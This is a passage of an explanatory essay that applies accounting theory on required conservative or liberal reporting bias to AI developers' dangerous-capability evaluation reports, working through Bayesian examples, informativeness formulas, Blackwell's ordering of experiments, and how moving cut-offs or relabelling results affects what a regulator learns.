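# Required Optimism or Pessimism in Competing Firms' Evaluation Reports

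## What is being reported, to whom, and what is a tilt?

A required tilt is a rule, known to readers, that makes every firm in an industry lean its reports in the same direction, toward either good news or bad news. Accountants call such a rule conservative if it favours bad news and liberal if it favours good news. Accounting theorists have studied whether these rules help or hurt the people who rely on the reports. The same question arises for developers of advanced AI, who test their own models for dangerous abilities and report on them. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes such tests as an increasingly important pillar of safety regulation.

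### A form with two boxes

Suppose two AI developers, Arden and Brill, have each finished a new model. A regulator wants to know whether either model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. Each developer sets its model twenty practice break-ins, and everyone has agreed beforehand that ten or more successes count as "dangerous". Arden's model succeeds at nine, and at three more after a hint from a tester. Brill's model succeeds at eleven, but Brill's engineers suspect that the solutions to two of the tasks were in its training data. The regulator's form has two boxes, "dangerous" and "safe", and no room for an explanation.

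An honest tester could tick either box for either model. Arden can count the hinted successes or ignore them, and Brill can strike out the two suspect tasks or keep them. Their choices will depend on some habit or rule for doubtful cases. The forms have a required tilt if the regulator orders both firms to tick "dangerous" whenever they are in doubt, and a chosen tilt if each firm settles on its own habit.

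Tests do sometimes give doubtful results of this sort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such doubt arises partly because the tests are indirect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a dangerous-capability evaluation as an attempt to find out whether a system is near or past a threshold of ability that unlocks severe harm. The threshold may be fairly abstract, so testers have to use stand-in tasks. For example, they cannot have an amateur build a bioweapon with a model's help, so they check whether the model helps the amateur pass a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen.

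### Good news for whom?

An evaluation is a test of an AI model. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do and how well, while a safety evaluation measures how safely it behaves, for instance whether it refuses to help a criminal. *PropensityBench* (2025) scored models on their propensity for harmful behaviour, compared the scores with a popular ranking of general ability, and found the two largely unrelated. For example, Claude 4 Sonnet ranked high on ability but showed a much lower propensity for harm than most of the models ranked above it. A judgment about danger needs both kinds of evidence, because two able models pose different problems if only one of them reliably declines to attack networks.

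The word "optimistic" is ambiguous when the form reports a capability. Suppose Arden counts the three hinted successes and reports twelve out of twenty. A customer shopping for an automated security tester would find the figure flattering and call Arden optimistic about its product. The regulator would see that the same figure is above the danger line and call Arden pessimistic.

The word "conservative" can also mislead. In accounting, it means leaning toward bad news. Chen, Mittendorf and Zhang (2010), in *Endogenous Accounting Bias when Decision Making and Control Interact*, define this precisely. In their model, a firm's prospects can take any value in a range, and the accounting system reports "Good" if the value reaches a threshold and "Bad" if it falls short. Suppose demand for a product is equally likely to be anywhere between 80 and 120 units. An unbiased system sets the threshold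 at the average, 100. A conservative system might set it at 110, so that it reports a demand of 105 as Bad even though 105 is above average. A liberal system might set it at 90 and report a demand of 95 as Good.

AI researchers sometimes use "conservative" for what an accountant would call liberal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes most AI risk evaluations as "conservatively biased" toward underestimating worst-case risk, because the worst behaviour that testers find is only a lower limit on the worst behaviour a model is capable of.

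From here on, "alarming" describes a report that the model is dangerous, and "reassuring" describes a report that it is safe. A pessimistic tilt makes alarming reports more frequent, whether the model is safe or dangerous, and an optimistic tilt does the same for reassuring reports. Accountants call these conservative and liberal reporting. The direction of a tilt doesn't depend on how customers or investors react to the news.

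### How a report changes the reader's beliefs

Suppose that before any form arrives, the regulator thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Arden's model is dangerous. This probability is the prior, and the regulator's probability after reading the form is the posterior. The difference between them should depend on the reporting process's detection rate and false-alarm rate. The detection rate is the probability of an alarming report when the model is dangerous, and the false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarming report when the model is safe.

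Take a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, and imagine a hundred models like Arden's, fifty of them dangerous. The dangerous fifty lead to forty alarming reports and the safe fifty lead to ten. So forty of the fifty alarming reports concern dangerous models, and the posterior after an alarming report is 80 percent. Of the fifty reassuring reports, ten concern dangerous models, which puts the posterior after a reassuring report at 20 percent. In general, with a prior p, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f:

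posterior after an alarming report = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

The regulator's final estimate depends a good deal on the prior. A regulator who starts at 10 percent ends at about 31 percent after the same alarming report and at about 3 percent after a reassuring one.

A high detection rate means little by itself. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same rule to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to bring out harmful behaviour. The reader multiplies the prior odds that the model is risky by the ratio of the chance of the observed result if the model is risky to its chance if the model is acceptable. If an attack succeeds 90 percent of the time against both kinds of model, the ratio is one and the reader learns nothing. Suppose instead that one attack succeeds against 90 percent of risky models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, while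 another succeeds against 90 percent and 85 percent. A single failure of the first attack is better evidence of safety than five failures of the second.

A single number that covers both the alarming and the reassuring report makes it easier to compare ways of reporting. If a model has probability p of being dangerous, uncertainty can be measured as p × (1 − p), the variance of a quantity that equals 1 if the model is dangerous and 0 if it is safe. This is highest at even odds, where it equals 0.25. In the example, it falls from 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16, after either report. The average reduction, 0.09, is the informativeness of the report. It is also the variance of the posterior, which is 0.3 above the prior half the time and 0.3 below it half the time, and 0.3 squared is 0.09. A perfect test would score 0.25 and a coin flip would score zero. The measure covers only knowledge and puts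 no extra weight on missing a dangerous model.

### Tilt, error, lie and silence

Suppose the regulator now requires doubtful cases to be counted as dangerous, and this raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by ten points. The gap between the two rates stays at sixty points, so this is a fixed-gap tilt. The opposite rule would lower both rates by ten points. With an even prior, the results are as follows.

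| | Optimistic tilt | No tilt | Pessimistic tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Posterior after an alarming report | 87.5% | 80% | 75% |
| Posterior after a reassuring report | 25% | 20% | 12.5% |

A regulator who knows about the pessimistic rule uses the last column. The rule makes alarms more common, so the regulator discounts them a little, but trusts a "safe" more than before because the firm must tick "dangerous" when in doubt. A regulator who did not know about the rule would use the middle column and be too worried either way, by five points after an alarming report and by seven and a half after a reassuring one. The informed regulator does not become more worried on average, because 60 percent of the reports lead to a posterior of 75 percent and 40 percent lead to 12.5 percent, which average to the prior of 50 percent.

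Disclosing a lean can be more useful than appearing neutral. *Special Interests and the Media* (Shapiro, 2014) models a journalist who reports to a voter, and in that model communication improves if the journalist discloses her political leanings.

To allow for a tilt, the regulator needs to know its direction and have at least a rough idea of the two rates, which is hard to get for AI tests. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, describes the closest earlier work as specific to one vendor, limited to a single capability, or made up of separate measurements that do not combine into one profile. If that is right, a regulator may need one set of rates for Arden and another for Brill. Another difficulty is elicitation, the effort and tools that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart point out that poor elicitation leads testers to believe,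 falsely, that a system cannot do a task. This amounts to an optimistic tilt, but a regulator who cannot tell how hard the testers tried does not know how much to correct for.

Random error can go in either direction. Brill's model might solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday, so a form that depends on the day will sometimes overstate the model's ability and sometimes understate it. This pulls the two rates toward each other, because more dangerous models slip through and more safe ones set off the alarm. A reader who fully understands the error still can't recover the information it destroyed. More testing reduces the error, but for rare harms the amount required can be enormous. Kaur considers how well a test of 520 prompts separates a model that misbehaves once in a thousand prompts from one that misbehaves once in two thousand. If the test finds no harm, the odds that the tester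 faces the worse model fall only to 0.77 of what they were. A regulator who began with even odds would still put the chance at about 44 percent.

A lie is a report that the developer knows to be false under the rule in force. Arden lies if it applies the regulator's rule in private, gets "dangerous", and ticks "safe". The lie misleads a regulator who trusts the form. A regulator who knows how often the developer lies can avoid false confidence but can't recover the lost information. For example, if a developer turns half of the alarming results in the untilted report into reassuring ones, the detection rate drops from 80 to 40 percent and the false-alarm rate from 20 to 10 percent, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 30. A regulator who knew the exact rate of lying would still put the probability of danger at 80 percent after an alarm, but a reassuring report would lower it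 only to 40 percent, compared with 20 percent if the developer were honest.

Silence is the hardest of the four for a reader to handle, because every published result can be true. Medical researchers call it reporting bias, which is easily confused with the accountants' term "biased reporting". Catalog of Bias' *Reporting biases* quotes a dictionary definition of it as the selective revelation or suppression of information. Suppose that Brill runs its test three times, with the untilted rates above and independent errors, and submits a reassuring result if it gets one. A dangerous model will produce at least one reassuring result about 49 percent of the time. If the regulator sees a reassuring result and assumes a single run, its posterior probability that the model is dangerous will be 20 percent, when the correct figure is 33 percent.

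The regulator could work that out if it knew the number of runs, but usually the difficulty is that it doesn't. *Media Mergers and Media Bias with Rational Consumers* (Anderson and McLaren, 2010) studies this problem with media owners who hold political views and a rational audience that understands their biases. In the model, owners can still influence opinion by withholding unwelcome facts, because the public does not know how much information a news organisation has and so cannot tell when it is holding something back. A required tilt does not solve this problem unless the rule also obliges firms to report every result.

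### The claim from accounting

When readers begin with neutral beliefs, a required tilt, whether optimistic or pessimistic, makes competing firms' reports more informative overall.

The claim comes from *Implications of biased reporting* (Friedman, Hughes and Saouma, 2016), an accounting paper on duopolies, or markets with two sellers. The sellers are ordinary producers that compete by choosing how much to make, which economists call Cournot competition. Each observes a shock, either to its own business or to the whole industry, and issues a noisy report with a bias that public policy has fixed in advance. Other accounting theorists have used the same approach. For example, *Market Exit Through Divestment* examines how a bias from the mandatory accounting system affects competition when investors can abandon a project midway.

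The decisions in the 2016 model are about output. Nobody in the model tests a product for danger, and no regulator approves or refuses one. Arden and Brill's regulator faces a different kind of decision, so applying the result to that regulator requires a separate argument.

Accounting theory is also divided on this. Chen and colleagues found that an unbiased system is best when a firm's owner uses the report only to make a decision and doesn't need to motivate a manager. In their model, though, the report has no random error. It shows whether demand meets a threshold, and a tilt moves that threshold rather than changing how often a noisy test gives a warning.

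## How can a required tilt make a report more informative?

Friedman and colleagues claim that a required tilt in either direction makes reports more informative for readers with neutral prior beliefs, who think good and bad news equally likely before seeing a report. This is surprising because the requirement doesn't give anyone a better test, and it isn't obvious why readers wouldn't simply correct for a tilt they all know about.

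In some reports, the tilt cancels out. Jiang (2021), in *Recent trends in analytical accounting research*, a set of slides for doctoral students, gives the example of an earnings report that always understates the true figure by five cents. A rational reader would add the five cents back and learn exactly as much as from an unbiased report.

When the form has only two boxes, the regulator can't undo the tilt by adding back a fixed amount. If Arden ticks "dangerous", the regulator can't tell whether the test gave a clear answer or Arden was following the rule for doubtful cases. The rule determines which clear results the doubtful ones are grouped with, which affects how much the regulator can learn.

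### A tilt that leaves the gap alone

Jiang describes the model that accounting theorists have often used for biased binary reports. Gigler and Hemmer proposed it in 2001, and Jiang lists the 2016 duopoly paper among those that use it. A firm's true earnings are either high or low, and so is its report. In the model, λ (lambda) represents the quality of the information underlying the report, and δ (delta) represents the report's bias.

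probability of a high report when earnings are high = λ − δ

probability of a low report when earnings are low = λ + δ

A positive δ is a conservative bias, because it makes low reports more common in both cases. For Arden and Brill, a low report is "dangerous", so the detection rate is λ + δ and the false-alarm rate is 1 − λ + δ. Raising δ adds the same amount to both rates, so this fixed-gap tilt keeps the difference between them at 2λ − 1. Since no probability can exceed one, δ can be at most 0.3 if λ is 0.7. At that limit, the detection rate is 100 percent and the false-alarm rate is 60 percent.

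The practice behind the algebra, as Jiang describes it, is that a conservative accountant demands more verification for good news than for bad.

This result depends on the assumption that the gap is fixed. Chen and colleagues instead modelled a bias that moves a cut-off, and found that the unbiased system is best if only decisions matter.

The following derivation is a reconstruction based on the signal model in Jiang's slides. It reaches the result stated in the abstract of the 2016 paper, but the paper's proof may differ because its model also includes the firms' output decisions.

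### The formula

As before, p is the prior probability that the model is dangerous, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. Write g for the gap, d − f, and r for the overall probability of an alarming report:

r = p × d + (1 − p) × f

The posterior after an alarming report is p × d / r. The difference between the posterior and the prior is how much a report changes the reader's estimate, which rises after an alarming report and falls after a reassuring one.

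rise after an alarming report = p(1 − p)g / r

fall after a reassuring report = p(1 − p)g / (1 − r)

The top line is the same in both. Only the bottom line differs, and it is the frequency of the report in question, so the rarer of the two reports always moves the reader further. Informativeness is the average of the squared movements, with each weighted by how often it happens:

informativeness = r × (rise)² + (1 − r) × (fall)² = p²(1 − p)²g² / [r(1 − r)]

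If p and g are fixed and only the tilt varies, the numerator doesn't change, so the tilt affects informativeness only through r(1 − r) in the denominator. That product is largest when r is one half. With an even prior and no tilt, exactly half of all reports are alarming, so informativeness is at its lowest. A tilt in either direction moves r away from one half and raises informativeness. In Jiang's notation, the formula for an even prior becomes (2λ − 1)² / [4(1 − 4δ²)]. Because the bias δ is squared, conservative and liberal biases of the same size are equally informative, which agrees with the abstract. This symmetry requires an even prior. For a reader who already leans one way, a tilt can make the report less informative.

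The improvement is small for the rates used so far, 80 and 20 percent. Informativeness is 0.090 with no tilt and about 0.094 when a rule raises or lowers both rates by ten points. Raising both rates as far as possible, to 100 and 40 percent, increases it to 0.107.

The effect is clearer with a weaker test, such as one with rates of 70 and 30 percent, a gap of forty points. With no tilt, its informativeness is 0.040. A pessimistic tilt to 90 and 50 percent raises this to 0.048. A full tilt in either direction, to 100 and 60 percent if pessimistic or 40 and 0 percent if optimistic, raises it to 0.0625. The regulator can therefore get over 50 percent more information from the same test by changing the instructions on the form.

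### What happens to the inconclusive results

The formula shows that the gain exists but not where it comes from. We can see the source by supposing that the test gives testers a conclusive and correct answer 40 percent of the time and otherwise gives them no information.

Suppose fifty out of a hundred models like Arden's are dangerous. The test identifies twenty of the dangerous models and twenty of the safe ones. Results for the remaining sixty, thirty of each kind, are inconclusive, but the form has only two boxes and the testers have to tick one.

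A neutral tester might toss a coin for each of the sixty models. Thirty of them, fifteen dangerous and fifteen safe, then go into the "dangerous" box with the twenty models that the test has shown to be dangerous. Thirty-five of the fifty models in that box are dangerous, so an alarming report means a 70 percent chance of danger. A model in the "safe" box has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. These figures are the same as the detection and false-alarm rates of the untilted test above.

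If the regulator instead orders the testers to count every inconclusive result as dangerous, the "dangerous" box holds all fifty dangerous models and thirty safe ones. A model in that box has a 62.5 percent chance of being dangerous, somewhat lower than before. But the "safe" box holds only the twenty models the test has shown to be safe, so the regulator can trust it completely.

When a coin toss decides the doubtful cases, some are reported as safe and others as dangerous, so the regulator can no longer pick out the twenty models proven dangerous or the twenty proven safe. Under a full tilt, all sixty doubtful models get the same report, which keeps one of the proven groups separate. If the tilt is optimistic, all sixty are reported as safe, and every alarming report concerns a model that really is dangerous.

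| Label for inconclusive results | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of danger after an alarming report | Chance of danger after a reassuring report | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "safe" | 40% | 0% | 100% | 37.5% | 0.0625 |
| Coin toss | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% | 0.040 |
| Five in six "dangerous" | 90% | 50% | 64% | 17% | 0.048 |
| All "dangerous" | 100% | 60% | 62.5% | 0% | 0.0625 |

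A partial tilt helps much less than a full one. If testers call five in six of the doubtful cases dangerous, five of the thirty models in the "safe" box are still dangerous, so the regulator must treat all thirty with some suspicion. This tilt is two-thirds of the way from the coin toss to the full tilt, but it gives the regulator only about a third of the benefit.

This assumes that the testers know nothing about the inconclusive cases. If their hunches about these cases were right 60 percent of the time, reports that followed the hunches would have an informativeness of about 0.068, slightly higher than under a full tilt that overrides them.

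### Is the gain real, or a product of the measure?

Under the coin toss, every report moves the regulator's estimate by 20 points, up or down. Under the full pessimistic tilt, 80 percent of the reports raise it by 12.5 points and 20 percent lower it by 50 points. The average movement is still 20 points, and a fixed-gap tilt never changes this average. It replaces many medium-sized changes with a few large ones and many small ones. A measure based on squares gives large changes more weight, so the gain might only be a result of the squaring.

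Jiang gives some support to that suspicion. The slides call λ the informativeness of the signal and describe overall informativeness as unaffected by bias, which seems to contradict the 2016 result. With an even prior, though, λ is the share of reports that are correct. In the example, the testers label seventy of a hundred models correctly under both the coin toss and the full tilt. The two statements are about different quantities, because the tilt gives the reader a better idea of which labels to trust without changing the share that are correct.

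Another common measure of uncertainty is entropy, which comes from information theory and is expressed in bits. A question at even odds has one bit of uncertainty, and a settled question has none. Jiang explains that some theorists prefer entropy to variance because, when an outcome could take many values, variance treats an even bet between the two extremes as more uncertain than an even spread over all the values, although the bet has only two possible results. This problem does not arise with just two states, dangerous and safe, and the two measures rank the forms in the same order. The coin toss removes about 0.12 bits of uncertainty on average, the partial tilt 0.15, and the full tilt 0.24, nearly twice as much as the coin toss.

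But a regulator doesn't necessarily benefit from learning more. Suppose it has one report, must declare the model dangerous or safe, and considers both mistakes equally bad. It will follow the report in every case. It will be wrong about fifteen safe models and fifteen dangerous ones under the coin toss, and about thirty safe models and no dangerous ones under the full pessimistic tilt. The error rate is 30 percent either way, even though the tilted report is more informative.

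A required tilt can help when a decision requires near-certainty. A regulator that approves a model only if the chance of danger is below 5 percent could approve twenty models under the full pessimistic tilt and none under the coin toss. It could also approve none under the full optimistic tilt, even though the two tilts have the same informativeness score. The score measures how much a reader learns on average, not whether the reader can use it.

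### Two reports about the same question

The extra information also becomes useful when the reader has more than one report. Engineers Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz (2020) reach a conclusion close to the accounting one in *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent in the Presence of Biased Information Providers*. Their examples of sources are news outlets, social network users, and sensors that give false alarms more readily than they miss an event, or the reverse. The reader consults several independent sources to answer a yes-or-no question with as few mistakes as possible. Each source has a fixed average error rate but can lean either way. With an even prior, fixing the error rate is the same as fixing the gap, so this is again a fixed-gap tilt.

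They prove that a reader who can choose among such sources does best when all of them lean as far as they can in the same direction. The proof uses the lowest error rate that a rational reader can achieve. Plotted against one source's bias, with the others held fixed, this error rate is a concave curve, which means that between any two of its points it never dips below the straight line joining them. Such a curve reaches its lowest value at one of its ends, so moderate bias is never strictly best. Comparing the combinations of extreme biases then shows that the sources should all lean the same way. If the prior is uneven, they should lean against the answer that seemed more likely beforehand. The reader is then wrong only when every source is wrong.

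With an even prior and the 70 and 30 percent test, their formulas give the following error rates.

| Number of independent reports | No tilt | Full tilt, all in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| One | 30% | 30% |
| Two | 30% | 18% |
| Three | 22% | 11% |

As the second row shows, adding a second neutral report doesn't reduce the error rate. If it agrees with the first, the regulator makes the same decision as before. If it disagrees, the regulator has even odds of being right. With two fully pessimistic reports, a single "safe" is enough to establish that the model is safe. The regulator makes a mistake only when both reports label a safe model unsafe, which happens to 36 percent of safe models and so to 18 percent of all models.

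The advantage of biased sources grows with the number of sources. Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz simulate five sources with a prior of 60 to 40 and an error rate of 30 percent, and find that the reader's error probability is about 0.165 with unbiased sources and about 0.02 with fully biased ones. They show that the ratio of the first probability to the second grows exponentially as sources are added, and faster when each source is more accurate. For the even prior and 30 percent error rate used here, each extra source eventually multiplies the ratio by about 1.5.

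These comparisons treat sources as independent because the reader in their model is "graph-blind", meaning it can't see how its sources are connected. The gains are therefore what such a reader expects. If two developers tested a model on the same faulty tasks, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the second report would add less than the table suggests.

It also matters that both firms tilt in the same direction. Suppose Arden and Brill each run an independent test on the same question, with the same rates as before. Two neutral reports have a combined informativeness of about 0.069, and two fully pessimistic reports have about 0.118. If Arden is fully pessimistic and Brill is fully optimistic, the figure is 0.100. Arden's report can then prove only safety and Brill's can prove only danger, so one of the two tests cannot settle the question, whatever the truth is. When both firms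 are fully pessimistic and the model is safe, either test could prove it.

This is a reason to prefer a common rule to a mixture of firms' own habits, but only when the firms report on the same fact. In the setting of Friedman and colleagues, that could be an industry-wide shock, such as a fall in demand that hits both sellers. If each firm instead reports on an unrelated shock to its own business, combining the two reports reveals nothing more about either shock, so any gain from a tilt must come from each report separately.

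### Adding a third box

The regulator could fix the problem with the coin toss by adding a place on the form for inconclusive results. Out of a hundred models, the three-way report correctly marks twenty "dangerous" and twenty "safe". It marks the other sixty "inconclusive", which leaves the regulator at 50 percent on those. The informativeness is 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.100, compared with 0.0625 for the best two-way form.

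No tilt can make a two-way report more useful than the three-way report, whatever the prior or the decision. A regulator who receives three-way reports can recreate any two-way report, for example by tossing a coin for each inconclusive case or by counting them all as dangerous. A regulator who receives two-way reports can't do the reverse, because it can't separate the proven cases from the doubtful ones. David Blackwell worked out the general conditions for ranking sources of information in this way in 1951, in work that Chen and colleagues call seminal.

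A tilted form and a neutral form can't be ranked like this. For example, the chance of danger after an alarm is 70 percent with the coin-toss form and 62.5 percent with the fully pessimistic form. A regulator that steps in only when the chance is above 65 percent can act on alarms from the coin-toss form but never on alarms from the fully pessimistic one, so the form with the lower informativeness score is more useful to it. The claim that a tilt makes reports more informative is therefore about an average, unlike the claim for the third box, which holds for every reader who understands the form.

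How much a tilt recovers depends on the strength of the test. If the test settles a share g of cases and the prior is even, the three forms score as follows:

coin toss = g² / 4

full tilt = g / [4(2 − g)]

three-way report = g / 4

The coin toss therefore keeps a fraction g of the information in the three-way report, and the full tilt keeps 1 / (2 − g). If the test settles 40 percent of cases, these fractions are 40 percent and 62.5 percent. If it settles only 10 percent, they are 10 percent and about 53 percent. If it settles 90 percent, they are 90 percent and 91 percent, so the instruction on doubtful cases hardly matters. A required tilt makes the biggest relative difference when the test settles few cases, but there is also less information to recover. When the test settles 10 percent of cases, even the three-way report removes only a tenth of the regulator's initial uncertainty.

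Accounting theorists focus on two-way reports, even though a third category would be much better, partly because accounting rarely allows one. Chen and colleagues describe accounting as essentially a process of classification, in which a company is a going concern or it isn't, an expenditure is an expense of the period or an investment, and an asset is short-term or long-term. A bookkeeper who can't decide whether a cost is an expense or an investment still has to enter it as one or the other. With categories this rigid, the choice is between a consistent lean and an arbitrary one, and the 2016 result gives a reason to prefer the consistent lean.

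Arden and Brill's regulator designed its own form and could add a box at any time. It could also ask Arden to report its nine unaided successes and three hinted ones separately. The regulator could then apply any rule it liked to doubtful cases, and change the rule later without asking Arden to run the test again.

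## When does a tilt destroy information or mislead a decision?

The full tilt in the break-in example raised informativeness by more than half, but under favourable assumptions. The rule changed only the labels of uninformative results, the regulator began at even odds, and the score measured the regulator's knowledge but not how the regulator would use it. Relaxing any of these assumptions can remove the gain, reverse it, or make one direction of tilt much better than the other. The numbers below for Arden and Brill's forms come from applying the informativeness formula to new cases and do not appear in the accounting papers.

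### Adding a constant to a score

Suppose the regulator replaces the two boxes with a blank space for the number of successful break-ins, and orders both firms to add two to their counts. Arden writes 11 instead of 9. As with Jiang's earnings report, a regulator who knows the rule can subtract two to recover the original count.

The tilt destroys information only at the top of the scale. If the form accepts nothing above 20, true counts of 18, 19 and 20 are all reported as 20, and the regulator can't tell them apart. That would hardly matter here, because all three are far above the ten successes that count as dangerous.

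The same order has a different effect if the form still has two boxes. A firm that adds two to its count before comparing it with ten effectively lowers the cut-off to eight.

### Changing labels at random

A regulator that wanted more caution could also order the firms to change every third "safe" report to "dangerous", whatever the test found. This counts as a pessimistic tilt because it makes alarms more frequent for both safe and dangerous models. Suppose the firms use the test with a detection rate of 70 percent and a false-alarm rate of 30 percent on 300 models, half of them dangerous. Without a tilt, they send 150 "safe" reports, 45 of them about dangerous models. Under the order, they change 50 of these reports to alarms, of which 15 on average concern dangerous models. Informativeness falls by half, from 0.040 to 0.020.

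The problem is which labels the firms change, not how many. If they changed fifty labels, all from the doubtful cases, informativeness would rise to 0.045.

| Rule | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of danger after an alarming report | Chance of danger after a reassuring report | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% | 0.040 |
| Fifty "safe" labels changed at random | 80% | 53% | 60% | 30% | 0.020 |
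| Fifty doubtful "safe" labels changed | 87% | 47% | 65% | 20% | 0.045 |

Under the random order, the models that keep the "safe" label are a random sample of those that had it before, so a model labeled "safe" still has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous. The models added to the "dangerous" group are mostly safe, so the regulator has less reason to trust that label and no more reason to trust a "safe" one.

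### Blackwell's ordering

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, gave a definition that lets us say when one report is better than another for every reader. He used the word "experiment" for any procedure whose outcome depends on the truth with known probabilities, which includes a test together with the form that reports it. One experiment is more informative than another if, for any decision, a decision maker can use it to achieve every pattern of expected losses that the other allows. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, proves that this is equivalent to the reader expecting to lose no more with the first experiment than with the second, in any decision problem and with any prior.

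An equivalent definition doesn't mention decisions. One report is better than another if someone who has the first could produce the second from it by adding randomness, without knowing the truth. Economists call the worse report a garbling of the better one. In 1951 Blackwell proved that the two definitions agree when there are only two possible states of the world, such as dangerous and safe, but he did not know whether they agree in general. After two other mathematicians proved that they do for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, Blackwell (1953) removed that restriction in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

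The order to change every third "safe" is a garbling, because a regulator with the untilted reports could get the same effect by rolling a die for each "safe" and changing it on a one or a two. The regulator doesn't have to do this, so the untilted reports serve it at least as well, whatever it believes beforehand and however harmful each kind of mistake would be. This holds even for a regulator that is most worried about missing a dangerous model.

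Blackwell also gives a check for reports with two possible outcomes, which compares the two posteriors each form produces from even odds. One form is better for every decision exactly when its higher posterior is at least as high as the other form's and its lower posterior is at least as low. The untilted form (70 and 30 percent) and the form that changes only doubtful labels (65 and 20) therefore both beat random relabelling (60 and 30). They can't be ranked against each other, because the untilted form has the more trustworthy alarm but the less trustworthy "safe".

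QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives another equivalent definition. One report is better than another in Blackwell's sense if and only if it lowers expected uncertainty at least as much under every concave measure of uncertainty. When the prior is even, a full tilt lowers expected variance and entropy more than the untilted form does. But the two forms can't be ranked in Blackwell's sense, so the untilted form must do better on some other concave measure.

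The lecture's numerical example drops the earlier assumption that clear results are always correct. In one state of the world, the test gives the first of three signals 60 percent of the time, the middle one 30 percent and the last 10 percent. In the other state, the percentages are reversed. Splitting the middle signal evenly between the other two gives a two-way report that is right 75 percent of the time, and the lecture's program finds no way to recover the original three-signal test by randomising that report.

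Suppose the three signals mean dangerous, inconclusive and safe, and the prior is even. The three-way report then has an informativeness of 0.089, compared with 0.0625 for a report that settles inconclusive results by coin toss. Replacing the coin toss with a full tilt in either direction raises informativeness only to 0.069, a gain of about a tenth. If the clear results were infallible, a tilt starting from the same rates of 75 and 25 percent would gain a third. A regulator that overestimates the reliability of the clear results will therefore overestimate the gain from a tilt.

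### Moving the cut-off

The most natural way to make the form more cautious is probably to lower the number of break-ins that counts as dangerous. This relabels scores that do carry information. A standard way to model this is to assume that scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, for both kinds of model, and that dangerous models score one standard deviation higher on average. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread within one kind of model.) With an even prior, a cut-off midway between the two averages gives nearly the same rates as the test above.

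| Cut-off | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of danger after an alarming report | Chance of danger after a reassuring report | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 69% | 31% | 69% | 31% | 0.037 |
| Half a standard deviation lower | 84% | 50% | 63% | 24% | 0.033 |
| One standard deviation lower | 93% | 69% | 57% | 18% | 0.024 |

Raising the cut-off by the same amounts gives the same informativeness scores, so at even odds a tilt in either direction does harm. This is the opposite of the fixed-gap result.

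A score midway between the averages is equally likely to come from a safe model or a dangerous one, so how the firm labels it matters little. A score half a standard deviation lower is about 1.6 times as likely to come from a safe model, and a score a full standard deviation lower is about 2.7 times as likely. When the rule requires firms to call such scores dangerous, it mislabels fairly good evidence of safety. The gap between the detection and false-alarm rates shrinks from 38 points with the cutoff at the midpoint to 34 with the cutoff half a standard deviation lower, and to 24 with it a full standard deviation lower.

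So the damage depends on how far the rule lowers the cut-off. Lowering it from ten break-ins to nine would catch Arden's model, a near miss. Lowering it to five would also catch many models whose scores were reasonable evidence that they were safe.

A moved cut-off is still less wasteful than random relabelling because it isn't a garbling of the original form. A regulator that approves a model only if the chance of danger is below 25 percent could approve nothing with the midway cut-off, but could approve about a third of all models with the cut-off half a standard deviation lower. The average reader learns less from the lower cut-off, but it makes the report useful to this regulator.

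### A reader who starts with an opinion

Friedman and colleagues find that conservative and liberal bias have different effects when readers don't start with neutral beliefs. If the regulator thinks only 10 percent of models like Arden's are dangerous, the untilted test, with rates of 70 and 30 percent, has an informativeness of 0.0058. The full pessimistic tilt, with rates of 100 and 60 percent, lowers this to 0.0056. The full optimistic tilt, with rates of 40 and 0 percent, raises it to 0.034, six times the pessimistic figure.

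Now suppose that ten out of a hundred models are dangerous. The test identifies four of these and 36 of the 90 safe ones, which leaves 60 doubtful cases, six of them dangerous. The pessimistic form picks out the 36 models that are certainly safe, which raises the regulator's estimate that each is safe from 90 to 100 percent. The optimistic form picks out the four that are certainly dangerous, which raises the estimate that each is dangerous from 10 to 100 percent.

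A moderate pessimistic tilt does worse than a full one. In the formula, informativeness is lowest when half of all reports are alarming. With a prior of 10 percent, the untilted test raises an alarm 34 percent of the time, so a growing pessimistic tilt lowers informativeness until the alarm rate reaches 50 percent, then raises it again. If the firms raise both rates by sixteen points, the alarm rate reaches 50 percent and informativeness falls to 0.0052.

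Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz seem to recommend the opposite, since they conclude that sources should lean against the answer that looked more likely beforehand, which here would mean a pessimistic tilt. But they hold the overall share of wrong reports constant, while a fixed-gap tilt lets that share change. With a prior of 10 percent, the full pessimistic tilt makes 54 percent of reports wrong, and the full optimistic tilt only 6 percent. A regulator that followed their advice without checking which quantity stays fixed could choose the wrong direction.

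Which tilt is better also depends on the prior probability that a model is dangerous, which may change. At a prior of 90 percent, the figures for the two tilts swap. By this measure, a regulator that required optimistic reporting while dangerous models were rare would have to require pessimistic reporting once they became common.

### What the mistakes cost

Whether a regulator that considers danger unlikely should require optimism also depends on the decision it must make. Suppose it must either block a model or allow its release. Blocking a safe model causes a loss of 1, releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 20, and correct decisions cause no loss. The prior probability of danger is still 10 percent. With no report, the regulator should block every model, because its expected loss is then 0.90 per model, compared with 2 if it releases them all.

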